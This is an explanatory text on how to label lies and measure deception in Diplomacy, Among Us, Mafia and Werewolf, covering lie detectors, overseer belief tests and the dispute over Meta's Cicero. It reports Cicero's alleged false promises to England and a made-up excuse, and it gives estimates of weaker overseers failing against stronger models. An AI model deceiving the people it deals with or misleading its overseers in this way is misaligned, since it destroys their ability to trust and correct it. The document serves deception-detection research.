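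The disagreement rate between the two people shows how well the instructions work. Suppose each calls 20 out of 200 statements lies, and they disagree on 16. They agree 92% of the time, but two people who picked their 20 lies at random would agree about 82% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. Of the 28 statements that at least one of them called a lie, both chose 12. A judge given such vague instructions can't be expected to find the right answer either.

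The experimenter then has to adjust for the way the sample was drawn. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 statements, and the audit takes 200 from each label:

| Judge's label | Statements | Sampled | Wrong in the sample | Estimated wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 1,000 | 200 | 30 (15%) | 150 |
| Honest | 9,000 | 200 | 4 (2%) | 180 |

The judge is wrong about 330 statements in all, or 3.3%. Its error rates on lies are much higher, since 15% of the statements it labels as lies are not lies, and it misses 180 of about 1,030 real ones. The number of missed lies is very uncertain, because four errors in 200 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.8% to 5%, or roughly 70 to 450 missed lies. If the budget allows more checking, most of it should go to statements labelled honest.

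The judge usually has to be given the speaker's role, because otherwise it can't determine whether "I'm a villager" is a lie. But knowing that the speaker is a werewolf may make the judge more likely to label anything that player says a lie. To measure this, the experimenter can take claims that don't depend on the role, such as "I voted for Emil yesterday", and show each one to the judge twice, once with the speaker as a werewolf and once as a villager. The rest of the material has to stay the same and fit both roles. If the verdict changes with the role, the judge is partly basing it on the role alone, and a detector trained on its verdicts will learn to do the same.

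## Labelling promises and intentions in Diplomacy

Unlike "I was in Medbay", the promise "I will support you into Tyrolia" is neither true nor false when a player says it. The order that will keep or break it doesn't exist yet, so it can't be checked against a card or role list. But a promise also conveys that the speaker plans to keep it, so it is a lie if the speaker has no such plan when making it. A speaker who plans to keep a promise and later decides otherwise has broken it but did not lie.

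A label for a promise therefore depends on what the sender planned when writing it. Researchers who study Diplomacy have tried asking the sender, comparing the promise with the sender's orders, and calculating whether the offer looks like a trap. Only the first method is meant to record the plan itself.

### Asking the sender

Peskov, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *It Takes Two to Lie*, collected 17,289 messages from 12 games between people. The players messaged each other through a bot, which held each message until the sender marked it as truthful or a lie. The receiver then marked whether they thought it was a lie. The researchers told players that lying typically means saying what you know to be false in an attempt to deceive the listener.

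The sender marks each message before anyone knows how the turn will end, so a player can't relabel a promise after breaking it. But each message gets only one mark, and players must mark any message that mixes truth with lies as a lie. A long message might contain an accurate warning about Russia and a false promise of support, and a detector trained on these labels would learn to classify both as lies.

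Players received at least $40 for finishing a game, and the winners shared another $24. A further $10 went to the player with the most successful lies, meaning messages that the sender had marked as lies and the receiver had believed. The prize gave liars a reason to mark their lies, since unmarked lies did not count. It also gave players a reason to mark true messages as lies, because receivers believed most messages. Peskov and colleagues kept the prize small for this reason and monitored the games. They found nobody who marked more than about 20% of their messages as lies. No payment rewarded receivers for judging messages correctly.

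Senders marked fewer than 5% of the messages as lies. In the nine games used for training detectors, they marked 591 of 13,132 messages, while receivers suspected 566. The totals are close, but they mostly refer to different messages. For 2,475 messages from the two test games, the published results imply these counts:

| | Receiver believed it | Receiver suspected a lie |
|---|---|---|
| Sender marked it truthful | about 2,144 | about 124 |
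| Sender marked it a lie | 165 | 42 |

The bottom row comes directly from the published counts. The top row follows from the receivers' F1 score for lies, which was 22.5%. F1 combines the share of suspicions that were right with the share of lies that receivers caught. If x is the number of truthful messages that receivers doubted, then

F1 = (2 × 42) / (2 × 42 + 165 + x) = 0.225,

which gives x ≈ 124. Receivers therefore caught 42 of 207 lies, or 20%. Peskov and colleagues write that humans spot 88.3% of lies, but that figure matches the share of all messages, true and false, that receivers judged correctly.

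The receiver's mark doesn't always record suspicion. In one game, Germany joked that it had been away brewing lagers. Italy replied that it would take the joke literally and give it a thumbs down, though it didn't think Germany had meant to deceive. Some messages have no receiver's mark, and the data files label these "NOANNOTATION".

Sources also disagree about how the sender's mark is coded. In the sample conversation on the University of Maryland's *Diplomacy* page, which distributes the data, "true" means truthful. Russia's opening offer of an alliance is labelled "false", and Russia later apologises for having stabbed (betrayed) Turkey. *PU-Lie* (2025), which reuses the data, describes "true" as meaning a lie, but also gives the share of deceptive messages as about 4.5%. Under that coding, about 95% of the messages would be lies, so it is worth counting the labels before training on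 them.

### Comparing the promise with the orders

The orders give evidence that doesn't depend on players being honest. Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2016) used game logs to identify friendships between players, but those logs did not record what the players intended. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) went further by comparing individual promises with the orders that followed.

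Their software first converts each message into a logical form that lists who will do what. This is difficult because a message may not name the units involved. If England offers to support Germany into Sweden, for example, a reader may have to work out from the map that England means its fleet in Norway and a German fleet in the neighbouring sea. People annotated 8,878 utterances to train the converter. About half (4,412) described no move, and only 598 had every detail filled in. The trained converter scored 66.6 out of 100 on a standard measure of overlap with the human annotations.

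The software then checks whether the promised action is among the orders the sender finally submitted:

BC(a, A) = 1 if a is not in A, and 0 if it is,

where a is the promised action, A is the set of final orders, and BC stands for "broken commitment". Agreeing to another player's proposal counts as promising to carry it out.

The researchers applied this to 24 games between people and Cicero, a Diplomacy program that Meta released in 2022. Cicero combines a language model with a separate planning system, so the results don't carry over to the language models of 2026. The human players knew they would face a bot.

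| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.8% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.6% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments per message than people did, but people suspected a lie in 14.4% of its messages, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people.

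These rates are percentages of all messages, most of which contain no promise that the software can check. If one message in ten contained such a promise, Cicero's rate of 0.8% would mean that it broke 8% of such promises to people. Vague messages lower the rate because they increase the total without adding promises that could be broken. This may explain why Jonathan May, one of the researchers, was still scathing about Cicero's conversation. In USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), he says that what Cicero writes is "not reflective of what it's actually doing."

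The software also makes mistakes. Experts reviewed 4,792 messages and judged 28 to be lies. The software flagged 39 messages, including 20 of those 28, so about half of its flags were wrong. In one false alarm, Italy agreed to a plan on condition that another unit was driven out of Serbia. The converter read this as a promise to move to Serbia, and the software recorded a broken commitment when Italy did not go there. The 19 false alarms amount to 0.4% of the honest messages. If that rate applied equally to people and Cicero, false alarms would make up about half of Cicero's recorded broken commitments to people and less than a third of the people's own. Correcting for them would then widen the gap between the two. But the study doesn't report separate error rates for people and Cicero, and the converter may be more accurate on one style of writing than the other.

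The main difficulty is that a broken promise need not have been a lie, and better conversion would not change that. The human players in these games marked their own messages as truthful or as lies, and experts independently labelled 1,611 of them. The senders marked 75 as lies and the experts found 16, but only three were on both lists. Many of the lies that only the sender marked were probably about relationships, such as a false offer of alliance, which no single order can contradict. The 13 that only the experts found are harder to explain. In one exchange, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message truthful and then moved into Burgundy. Wongkamjan and colleagues think that some players were honest at first and then changed their minds. That is plausible, but France could also have marked its message wrongly, and the orders would be the same either way.

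They still count an unannounced change of plan as deception because it leaves the listener with a false belief and may affect what the listener does. This label is reasonable for studying whether players can rely on each other, but it would be a poor one for training a lie detector, since the text of a sincere promise contains no lie.

When all the players are programs, an experimenter can avoid the conversion step by having them make promises in a fixed format. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022), Diplomacy agents agreed on formal contracts about their joint plans. A program can identify a breach of such a contract without interpreting English, but it can't determine whether the agent meant to keep the contract when it signed.

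### Valuing the offer

*Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CTRL-D, a method that uses three numbers to assess whether an offer to a player is too good to be true. CTRL-D calculates them using the part of Cicero that estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves.

Suppose Italy writes to Austria, "Move to Tyrolia, and my army in Venice will support you." Support adds one unit's strength to another's move. If Austria accepts, its army leaves Vienna and can't defend Trieste, an Austrian city that counts towards victory. Italy could then attack Trieste. The values below are invented for illustration:

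| Austria's move | Italy supports as promised | Italy attacks Trieste |
|---|---|---|
| To Tyrolia, as Italy asks | Austria 0.30 | Austria 0.14, Italy 0.28 |
| To Trieste, Austria's own plan | Austria 0.24 | Italy 0.20 |

The three numbers are:

- Bait, Austria's gain from accepting if Italy keeps its word: 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06.
- Switch, Austria's loss if it accepts and Italy betrays it: 0.30 − 0.14 = 0.16.
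- Edge, Italy's gain from Austria accepting when Italy plans to attack: 0.28 − 0.20 = 0.08.

All three are positive, so the offer is attractive to Austria but dangerous to accept, and Italy would gain by breaking it. Italy therefore has a motive to lie, but all three are also positive for many honest offers between neighbours.

CTRL-D passes the three numbers and a numerical representation of the message's text to a small neural network that predicts whether the sender marked the message as a lie. The network is trained on the labels of Peskov and colleagues, so CTRL-D cannot replace those labels as ground truth. In a test on 1,000 messages, 80 of which were lies, it flagged 20 messages, and 19 of those were lies. Its precision (the share of flags that were right) was 0.950, and its recall (the share of lies that it caught) was 0.238. With only 20 flags, the true precision could plausibly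 be from about 75% to nearly 100%.

The researchers compared this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, which received the message, the board and the orders Cicero predicted for the sender. It flagged nearly half of all messages, and fewer than one in ten of its flags were right. It tended to treat any difference from Cicero's prediction as a sign of deception, though a Diplomacy player often has several sensible moves.

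CTRL-D's one false alarm shows the limit of judging by motive. Germany promised Russia that it would not interfere with a manoeuvre, and kept the promise even though it could have gained in the short term by breaking it.

The method could not have caught 41 of the 61 lies it missed, because they proposed no move that the software could put into logical form. When the researchers corrected the logical forms of the other 20 by hand, recall rose only to 0.300. They also sorted all 842 lies in the full data set by keyword. They classed 286 as deceptive moves because these contained a word such as "support", "attack" or "convoy". That is about a third of the lies and under 1.7% of all messages. This suggests that most lies in Diplomacy are about something other than a specific move, though a keyword search is crude.

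The researchers then ran CTRL-D on games that Meta had supplied, where the senders had not marked their messages. It flagged 1.4% of messages, with a precision of 0.727. The drop from 0.950 is hard to interpret because the label had changed. Human reviewers now judged each flag by comparing the sender's promise with the final orders, so a sincere promise that the sender later broke could count as a correct detection.

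### A promise at 10:00 and a different order at 10:30

The difference between the methods is easiest to see when a plan changes. Suppose Italy sends Austria the offer above at 10:00 and means it. At 10:20, Russia tells Italy that Austria is about to attack Venice, and Italy decides to strike first. At 10:30, Italy orders its army in Venice to attack Trieste.

The table compares this case with two others that begin with the same message on the same board. In the second, Italy plans the attack from the start. In the third, Italy also plans to attack at first, but changes its mind at 10:20 and gives the support it promised.

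| | Italy changes its mind | Italy always plans to attack | Italy relents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan at 10:00 | support | attack | attack |
| Order at 10:30 | attack | attack | support |
| Sender's mark, if candid | truthful | lie | lie |
| Promise compared with order | broken | broken | kept |
| Bait, switch and edge | 0.06, 0.16, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.16, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.16, 0.08 |
| Promise compared with plan at 10:00 | not a lie | lie | lie |

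Comparing the promise with the order wrongly labels the Italy that changed its mind as lying and the one that relented as honest. CTRL-D uses the same text and the same three numbers in every case, so it must give all three the same label. The sender's mark is right in all three if Italy is candid, but nobody can check it. A plan stored at 10:00 gives the same labels as a candid mark, and it records a specific order that the experimenter can examine.

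The experimenter should compare each message with the plan in force when the player wrote it. If Austria asks at 10:25 whether Italy will still help, and the Italy that changed its mind answers "Yes", that answer is a lie even though the original promise was not. If Italy says nothing after 10:20, it has not lied, but Austria is still relying on a promise that Italy no longer means to keep. An experimenter who wants to study this can record when the plan changed and label the silence separately.

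A plan from earlier in the turn may be out of date. In the 24 games with Cicero, the human players entered their intended moves before negotiations began, which let the researchers measure whether the talks had persuaded anyone. If Italy had entered "Venice holds" at 9:50 and decided at 9:58 to support Austria, a sincere promise of that support would look like a lie when compared with the earlier entry. A bot like the one Peskov and colleagues used could hold back a promise until the sender had entered a draft order for the unit concerned. Players would find this tiresome, so the bot could require draft orders for only a random sample of messages.

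When a language model is playing, the software can require it to enter a complete set of draft orders in a private field with every message. The model might still write a false plan. To check, the experimenter can make ten copies of the game as it stood at 10:00 and tell the model in each copy to submit its orders immediately. If the stored plan is to support but nine copies attack Trieste, the plan is probably not what the model would have done. If five copies attack and five give support, the model may not have settled on a plan, and it is better to leave the promise unlabelled.

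### The dispute over Cicero

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) introduced Cicero in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* as a program that could negotiate with people in ordinary language. They said they had controlled its dialogue so that it was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", a claim that *We need to talk about Cicero* quotes and disputes.

Meta's case rests on how Cicero produces messages. The program first chooses moves for itself and its partner, then writes messages based on them. Meta says these plans are often good for both sides. The developers also trained Cicero on a subset of human messages selected for truthfulness. On Reddit, MetaAI_Official acknowledged that Cicero might change its mind and not make the moves it had discussed, but maintained that it "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". On this account, Cicero is like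 the Italy that changes its mind at 10:20.

In Screenshot's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans*, Noam Brown, one of the developers, makes the narrower claim that the team filtered out the most extreme forms of deception, but that the bot will sometimes "strategically leave out information."

In the survey *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues argue that Meta was wrong. They say a commitment is honest only if the speaker means it when making it and then keeps it. They read transcripts of Cicero's games and found what they consider failures of both kinds.

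The survey's main example is a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. The survey argues that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero promised to defend England only after planning the attack with Germany. In another example, Cicero agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.

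The second example fits Meta's account well enough, since Cicero could have intended to keep the agreement at first. The first example is much harder to reconcile with that account. Meta's best reply would be that Cicero replans repeatedly, so it might have dropped the attack when it wrote to England and returned to it when it next wrote to Germany. The order of the messages makes this seem unlikely but doesn't rule it out. Better evidence would be the planned moves that Cicero used to generate its message to England. If they included the attack, the promise was false when Cicero made it; otherwise, the message matched its plan at that moment.

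Even that record might not settle the dispute, because the two sides use different definitions. Meta's defence concerns what Cicero intended. *AI Deception* defines deception as the systematic production of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, whether or not the system intends it. Suppose a program made one plan when writing to England and another when writing to Germany. Each message could match the program's plan at the time, and England would still be misled. If the program did this regularly, it would be deceptive by the survey's definition even though it could be honest by Meta's.

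The counts from the 24 later games don't settle the matter either. Cicero broke commitments made in 0.8% of its messages to people, which is compatible with "largely honest", at least about specific moves. But the software that produced the count can't detect a false offer of friendship, and the count doesn't show which of the broken promises were false from the start. The survey's examples show that troubling cases occurred, but not how common they were, because the researchers picked them out of the transcripts.

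One of the survey's examples is a false excuse rather than a promise. After a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A log of the outage would show that the reply was false, but no order or stored plan could. Whether the reply was also a lie depends on whether Cicero had any information about the outage when it answered.

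## Establishing that an overseer was fooled

A label can show that a statement was a lie, but not that anyone believed it. Suppose an overseer reads the chat from a six-player game of Among Us in which Red is the only impostor, and must name one player to eject. Red denies killing anyone, and the overseer names Yellow. Red's lie may have fooled the overseer, but the overseer could also have reached this verdict in other ways.

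| State | What happened | Overseer's belief that Red is guilty | Best inference from the same view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misled | Red's denial drew suspicion away from Red | falls because of the denial | may fall too |
| Uninformed | nobody had said anything useful | stays near 1/6 | also near 1/6 |
| Wrong despite good evidence | two players reported seeing Red leave the body, and the overseer missed the point | stays low | high |
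| Right belief, wrong action | the overseer suspected Red most but named Yellow | high | usually high |

To tell these apart, the experimenter needs the overseer's belief before and after the denial, the overseer's decision, and the best inference anyone could have drawn from what the overseer saw. In the Diplomacy data, receivers judged each message only after reading it, so their marks can't show what they thought beforehand.

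An overseer can be in two of these states at once. In Kuhn poker, a bluff misleads a player holding Q even if that player reasons perfectly. In conversation, a lie may succeed only because the listener ignores good evidence against it. The experimenter should record both states, because the poker player needs more information, while the careless listener needs to make better use of the information already available.

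### A denial that halves suspicion

Before Red speaks, the overseer has no reason to single anyone out and gives Red a probability of 1/6. After the denial, that falls to 1/12. Log loss measures how far a belief is from the truth. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, so lower is better:

- before the denial, −ln(1/6) = 1.79;
- after the denial, −ln(1/12) = 2.48;
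- the increase is ln 2 = 0.69.

Halving the probability that an overseer gives the truth always adds 0.69 to the log loss. The Kuhn bluff that lowers this probability from 1/2 to 1/4 for a holder of Q therefore also adds 0.69. An overseer who gives the truth a probability of zero has an infinite log loss, so the experimenter should set a minimum probability, such as 1%, before the experiment starts.

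The size of the fall also shows how much weight the overseer gave the denial. The odds against Red being the impostor rose from 5:1 to 11:1, which is correct if an innocent player is 2.2 times as likely as an impostor to say those words. But a bare denial is easy to make, and impostors probably offer one about as often as crewmates do. If so, the probability should have stayed at 1/6, and the overseer was gullible. If Red had instead given a detailed alibi of a kind that crewmates offer 2.2 times as often as impostors, a perfect reasoner would also have ended at 1/12, so the overseer would still have been misled, but not through bad reasoning.

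Some researchers score only the listener's final belief. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) calls the distance between that belief and the true state "belief misalignment". Of the measures it compared, this one correlated best with people's ratings of how deceptive a dialogue was. But it is a poor test of whether a lie fooled someone, because an overseer who hears no lies and gives the true state a probability of 1/6 throughout still has a log loss of 1.79.

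### Replaying the game without the denial

Something other than the denial may have caused the fall from 1/6 to 1/12. Other players may have spoken between the two readings, or the overseer may have given a different answer just because it was asked again. To test whether the denial caused the fall, the experimenter restores a copy of the overseer from just before the denial, replaces the denial with a neutral remark, keeps everything else the same and asks again.

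In each row below, the overseer's belief in the original game ended at 1/12.

| Belief without the denial | Log loss without it | Increase due to the denial | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.39 | 1.10 | other evidence pointed to Red, and the denial more than cancelled it |
| 1/6 | 1.79 | 0.69 | the denial explains the whole fall |
| 1/12 | 2.48 | 0 | something else caused the fall |
| 1/24 | 3.18 | −0.69 | the denial left the overseer closer to the truth |

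The before-and-after readings are the same in every row, so only the replay can distinguish these cases. The definition of a misleading act also requires a comparison with another available statement, which the replay provides.

If somebody has just accused Red, deleting Red's denial makes Red look evasive, so the replay compares a lie with a suspicious silence. Trying several replacements, such as "I have nothing to add" and a truthful remark about tasks, would show whether the result depends on the wording. Later speakers may also respond to the denial, and their responses would make no sense without it, so the cleanest reading comes straight after the denial, before anyone else speaks. To measure the effect on a whole meeting, the experimenter must have the players generate the rest of it again, many times with the denial and many times without it.

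An experimenter can't restore a human overseer to an earlier state, but can randomly assign overseers to read one version or the other and compare the groups. This gives the average effect of the denial but can't show which individuals it fooled.

### Asking copies of the players

Asking overseers what they believe, like asking speakers about their own lies, may change what they do next. *MafiaScope* therefore questions copies of the players and keeps the answers out of the players' game histories. After each public message in a seven-player game of Mafia, the software builds a separate request for every living player, containing that player's instructions, the conversation it has seen and a question. For one question, the copy guesses the other players' roles and gives its confidence in each guess, and the software checks the guesses against the roles in the game engine. For another, the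 copy ranks players from most to least suspicious.

The researchers searched 113,794 messages in the players' saved histories and found no trace of these questions. They also ran 240 games, half of them with questioning. The Mafia won 84 of 120 games with questioning and 89 of 120 without, a difference of 4.2 percentage points that could easily be chance. The 95% interval runs from a Mafia win rate 15.3 points lower with questioning to one 7.1 points higher, so the games alone cannot rule out a moderate effect. The search is stronger evidence that questioning didn't affect play, because a question that never enters a player's history has no obvious way to influence that player.

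The answers can still be unreliable. The researchers took nine saved moments, asked for a ranking five times at each, and compared the top suspects in pairs. In 42 of 90 pairs, the two answers named different players. All the disagreement came from introductions and night phases, when players often had little information. The 30 pairs from voting and discussion all agreed. This would happen if uninformed players had to name somebody and picked a different person each time. Nine moments are too few to establish that, but repeating a question is an easy way to check whether an overseer has a firm belief.

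A firm belief can also be wrong. In 30 games, players outside the Mafia made 722 role guesses with a stated confidence of at least 80%. These guesses had an average confidence of 89.6%, but only 61.4% of them were correct.

Comparing these reports with votes helps to identify players who vote against their own beliefs. In the same 30 games, 176 of 204 votes went to the player the voter had just ranked most suspicious. In one recorded game, a player called Gray privately labelled Logan as Mafia, which was correct, and Bailey as a villager, but then voted for Bailey. Someone looking only at the votes would probably conclude that Logan had fooled Gray.

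Bailey's answers in that game are harder to interpret. Bailey had ranked Logan as the top suspect, but switched to Gray after Finley, another member of the Mafia, criticised Gray. Bailey later voted for Gray. The change in ranking suggests that Finley misled Bailey. But when asked about roles, Bailey kept calling Gray a villager, with confidence falling only from 80 to 75. An experimenter could avoid much of this ambiguity by asking for the probability that each player is an impostor and requiring the probabilities to add up to the known number of impostors.

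*MafiaScope* can also resume a saved game with different words. For each of 11 voting decisions, the researchers had the model generate 500 possible statements, kept 19 varied alternatives plus the original, and played each version to the end once. The villagers won 26 of the 220 games. They lost all 11 games that used the original statement, but that would happen nearly a quarter of the time even if the originals were as likely to win as the average alternative.

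These replays don't show whether a particular lie fooled anyone. A replacement could change the speaker's vote as well as the wording, and the researchers switched off the questions during the replays, so they didn't record what anyone believed afterwards. To test a lie, an experimenter would need to keep the vote fixed, change only the false claim, and question the listeners immediately, several times for each version.

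### How accusations move a listener

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) published the closest measurement to the before-and-after test in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* They generated 200 seven-player Werewolf games and marked 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another. They then gave 40 open-weight model configurations the view of a surviving village-side player. Each model first rated the accuser and the target from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly werewolf). It then read the message and its own earlier ratings, and reported how far each rating had moved, again from −3 to +3.

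A direct accusation raised suspicion of the target by an average of 0.98 when it came from a village-side player and 0.74 when it came from a werewolf. The models also became less suspicious of the accuser, even when the accuser was a werewolf.

When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the target rose by almost the same amount whether the accuser was a werewolf (0.96) or not (0.94). Yang and colleagues take this as a sign of credulity, which it could be, but a reasonable listener who cannot see roles would also respond the same way to two accusers who seemed equally trustworthy. Whether the models were too trusting depends on how often accusers who seemed that trustworthy were right. Testing this would require an estimate of the best inference a listener could make from the same information.

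The evidence of poor reasoning is clearer when the models already distrusted the accuser. After a distrusted werewolf accused someone, suspicion of the werewolf fell by 0.56 among models with up to 4 billion parameters and rose by 0.47 among those with at least 30 billion. The larger models seem to have used their earlier distrust, while the smaller ones mostly followed the accusation.

A rise in suspicion can be a move toward the truth, because werewolves sometimes accuse each other. The published averages group messages by the accuser's side but not the target's, so they cannot show how often an accusation misled anyone. The question itself may also have encouraged a change, because the model saw its earlier rating and had to report how far that rating had moved. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this could anchor the answers. Asking the same question after a neutral message would measure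 how much movement comes from the question alone.

### The best inference from the same view

An overseer who gives Red only a 1/6 chance of being an impostor may have missed a clue or had none to find. To tell which, the experimenter has to know what a good reasoner would have concluded from what the overseer saw. In Kuhn poker, Bayes' rule gives the exact answer if the players' strategies are known. Conversation games have no such formula, but their rules can still eliminate some possibilities. For example, if impostors never kill each other, every victim is innocent.

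The role summaries in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* can serve as an approximate benchmark, because they use only what the observer can see. When something relevant happens, the program that computes them adds an amount to the log-odds of each role:

change = weight of the event × direction of the evidence × credibility of the source.

Suppose the probability that Red is a werewolf is 1/6, which is log-odds of −1.61. A fairly credible player then claims to be the Seer and to have found that Red is a werewolf. If the weight is 1.5, the direction +1 and the credibility 0.8, the log-odds rise by 1.2 to −0.41, and the probability rises to 40%. An experimenter can therefore trace every change to its cause. But the researchers set the weights by hand and do not claim the resulting probabilities are accurate, so an overseer who disagrees with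 the program may be more accurate.

The program is most useful for showing whether the evidence points strongly to one player. If it rates all players about equally suspicious, an overseer who picks the wrong one was probably uninformed. If it rates one player highly suspicious and the overseer ignores that player, the case deserves a closer look. The researchers suggest sorting such disagreements into harmful mistakes, departures justified by something the program did not account for, and strategic choices, such as a werewolf voting against a teammate to look innocent. They have not tested this classification on a large scale.

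Players' actions matched the program's recommendations only about 21% of the time. Because the recommendations came from the program, this doesn't mean the players acted against their own beliefs. *MafiaScope* compared votes with the players' own rankings and found that they matched 86.3% of the time. The two studies used different games, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they show why an experimenter needs both kinds of belief. Without the overseer's own report, the experimenter can't tell whether the overseer misread the evidence or held a correct belief and failed to act on it.

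A second benchmark would give the overseer's exact view to several strong readers, human or machine, who have no part in the game. If some reliably identify Red, the view contained usable evidence. If none does, the overseer was probably uninformed, though a better reader might still have found usable evidence.

### What ejections and wins can show

Most studies report only outcomes, which are easy to collect. In *QUACK*, the crew ejected the impostor after 75.2% of the meetings in which the impostor made a claim that the log proved false. The paper calls this the lie detection rate. It ranged from 58.4% with Claude Opus 4.7 as the crew to 86.8% with GPT-5.5.

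The name overstates what the number shows. A crew member may have seen the killing, in which case the crew would have ejected the impostor whatever it said. The paper gives no comparable rate for meetings in which the impostor told no checkable lie, so readers can't tell whether lying helped or hurt. The other 24.8% of meetings don't show that the lie worked either, because the crew may have had no good evidence, or several members may have suspected the impostor while the vote ended in a tie. A vote also combines the beliefs of several players, so a lie may fool two of them without changing the result. The researchers leave the question of how convincing the lies were to future work.

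Engels and colleagues used wins to compare how detection and deception improve with general ability. Their Mafia games had five villagers and one Mafia player. They converted the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess, giving each model one rating as a villager and another as Mafia. The villagers' chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((M − V)/400)),

where V is the rating of the villagers' model and M that of the Mafia's. Equal ratings give a 50% chance.

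The villager and Mafia ratings both rose roughly in a straight line with a model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers. The villager rating rose faster, so greater general ability helped detection more than deception. Suppose each extra point of general rating adds 1 point to the villager rating and 0.6 to the Mafia rating. If both sides start with equal ratings and gain 100 points of general rating, the villagers' chance of winning rises from 50% to about 56%.

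This is encouraging for oversight between equally able models, but the usual worry is a weaker overseer. Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight in Mafia has a 13.5% chance of success across a 400-point gap in general ability, even if trusted models supervise stronger ones in a chain with the best number of steps. The 14 models on their list span only 274 points, so this estimate extends the lines well beyond the data. The models also date from early 2025 or earlier, and the slopes may differ for current ones.

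Wins also depend a good deal on luck. If the village ejected a random player every day, it would still win 37.5% of these games if play opened with a vote, or 46.7% if it opened with a killing. A village that wins more often than it would by random ejection must be using some evidence. If it wins much less often, the discussion is probably leading it away from the truth, which is evidence that the Mafia player misleads the group. But the win rate can't be used to tell which lie was responsible or which villagers believed it.

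### A detector that reads transcripts

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Kao, Vats and Davis, 2026) used an outside overseer to compare how well models and people deceive. GPT-4-Turbo read transcripts of 35 Mafia games played by GPT-4o and 28 played by people, and tried to name the two Mafia players in each. The researchers removed the roles of voted-out players from the transcripts and gave GPT-4-Turbo each game up to the end of day one, then day two, and so on. The figures below show how often it named at least one Mafia player.

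| Transcript up to | GPT-4o games | Human games | Random guess, ten players | Random guess, leaving out night victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 31.4% | 46.4% | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| Day 2 | 51.4% | 57.1% | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Day 3 | 68.8% | 73.9% | 37.8% | 46.4% |
| Day 4 | 78.0% | 62.5% | 37.8% | 52.4% |

Overall, the detector succeeded on 52.3% of the GPT-4o transcripts and 58.6% of the human ones. The researchers conclude that the models deceive better than people do, but the results are too weak to support that conclusion. The gap of about six points could easily be chance, and the 198 transcripts come from only 63 games. On day four, the models were easier to catch, although only nine GPT-4o games and eight human games lasted that long.

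The last column of the table also affects how to interpret the results. The Mafia kill only innocent players, so a random guesser should exclude the night's victims. Averaged over all the GPT-4o transcripts, this raises the random baseline from 37.8% to about 43%. Some of the detector's improvement from day to day may therefore come from ruling out victims rather than from recognizing who was lying.

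The GPT-4o games were also much longer, averaging about 29,500 words compared with about 430 for the human games. Kao and colleagues reject the idea that long transcripts overwhelmed the detector, because its accuracy rose as it read more. Elimination could also account for part of that rise. The human games may also have been in GPT-4-Turbo's training data, since other researchers had published them with the roles.

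Even a large and reliable gap would not show that the models' lies were more convincing, because the researchers use role labels and never measure the detector's belief before and after a statement. The detector could fail because a lie misled it, because the transcript contained no useful evidence, or because it overlooked the evidence that was there.

### A good move based on a wrong belief

Outcomes can also hide a successful deception. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a game in which Alex, a weak player, faced a chess computer with advice from three stronger players. A separate person randomly chose one adviser to be honest and two to be dishonest, and told them their roles privately. Alex knew that two were lying but not which two.

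At the end, Alex put a 70% probability on Aphyer being the honest adviser and 30% on Zane, but Aphyer was lying and Zane was honest. The other liar had already confessed, so someone with no other information would have given Aphyer and Zane 50% each. Alex's log loss on who was honest was 0.51 higher than that of an even guess. Alex still won, so by the result alone the dishonest advisers failed.

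One piece of advice left Alex with a more accurate view of the chess position but a less accurate view of Aphyer, the adviser who gave it. Zane recommended an aggressive queen move, and Aphyer made up a warning that the queen might get trapped. Alex chose a safer move. Computer analysis later showed that the danger was real, so the invented warning had saved Alex from a serious mistake. Aphyer said it also increased Alex's trust in him.

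Aphyer had planned to earn Alex's trust with mostly good advice and betray it later, but the computer played so badly that the game ended before the betrayal. Against a stronger opponent, Alex might well have lost because of this mistaken trust. This was a single game, and nobody recorded Alex's beliefs during it. If Alex had privately rated each adviser's honesty after every move, researchers could see when the trust began to grow and which advice came just before it.

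## Testing a lie detector against the labels

A lie detector gives each statement a score, and the experimenter compares the scores with the labels. The detector may use text or, if it is a probe, a model's internal activations. A good result can mean that the detector detects lies, but it can also come from test data too similar to the training data, or from some other cue that tends to accompany lies.

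### Scoring the detector

The experimenter first divides the games into training, validation and test sets. All the statements from one game belong in the same set, as in the metadata test described earlier. If a detector trains on half of Red's statements from a game, it may match the other half to them by the names and rooms they mention. With role labels, all of Red's statements in that game have the same label, so the detector could then label the other half correctly from the match alone. Altered replays should stay in the same set as the original game for the same reason.

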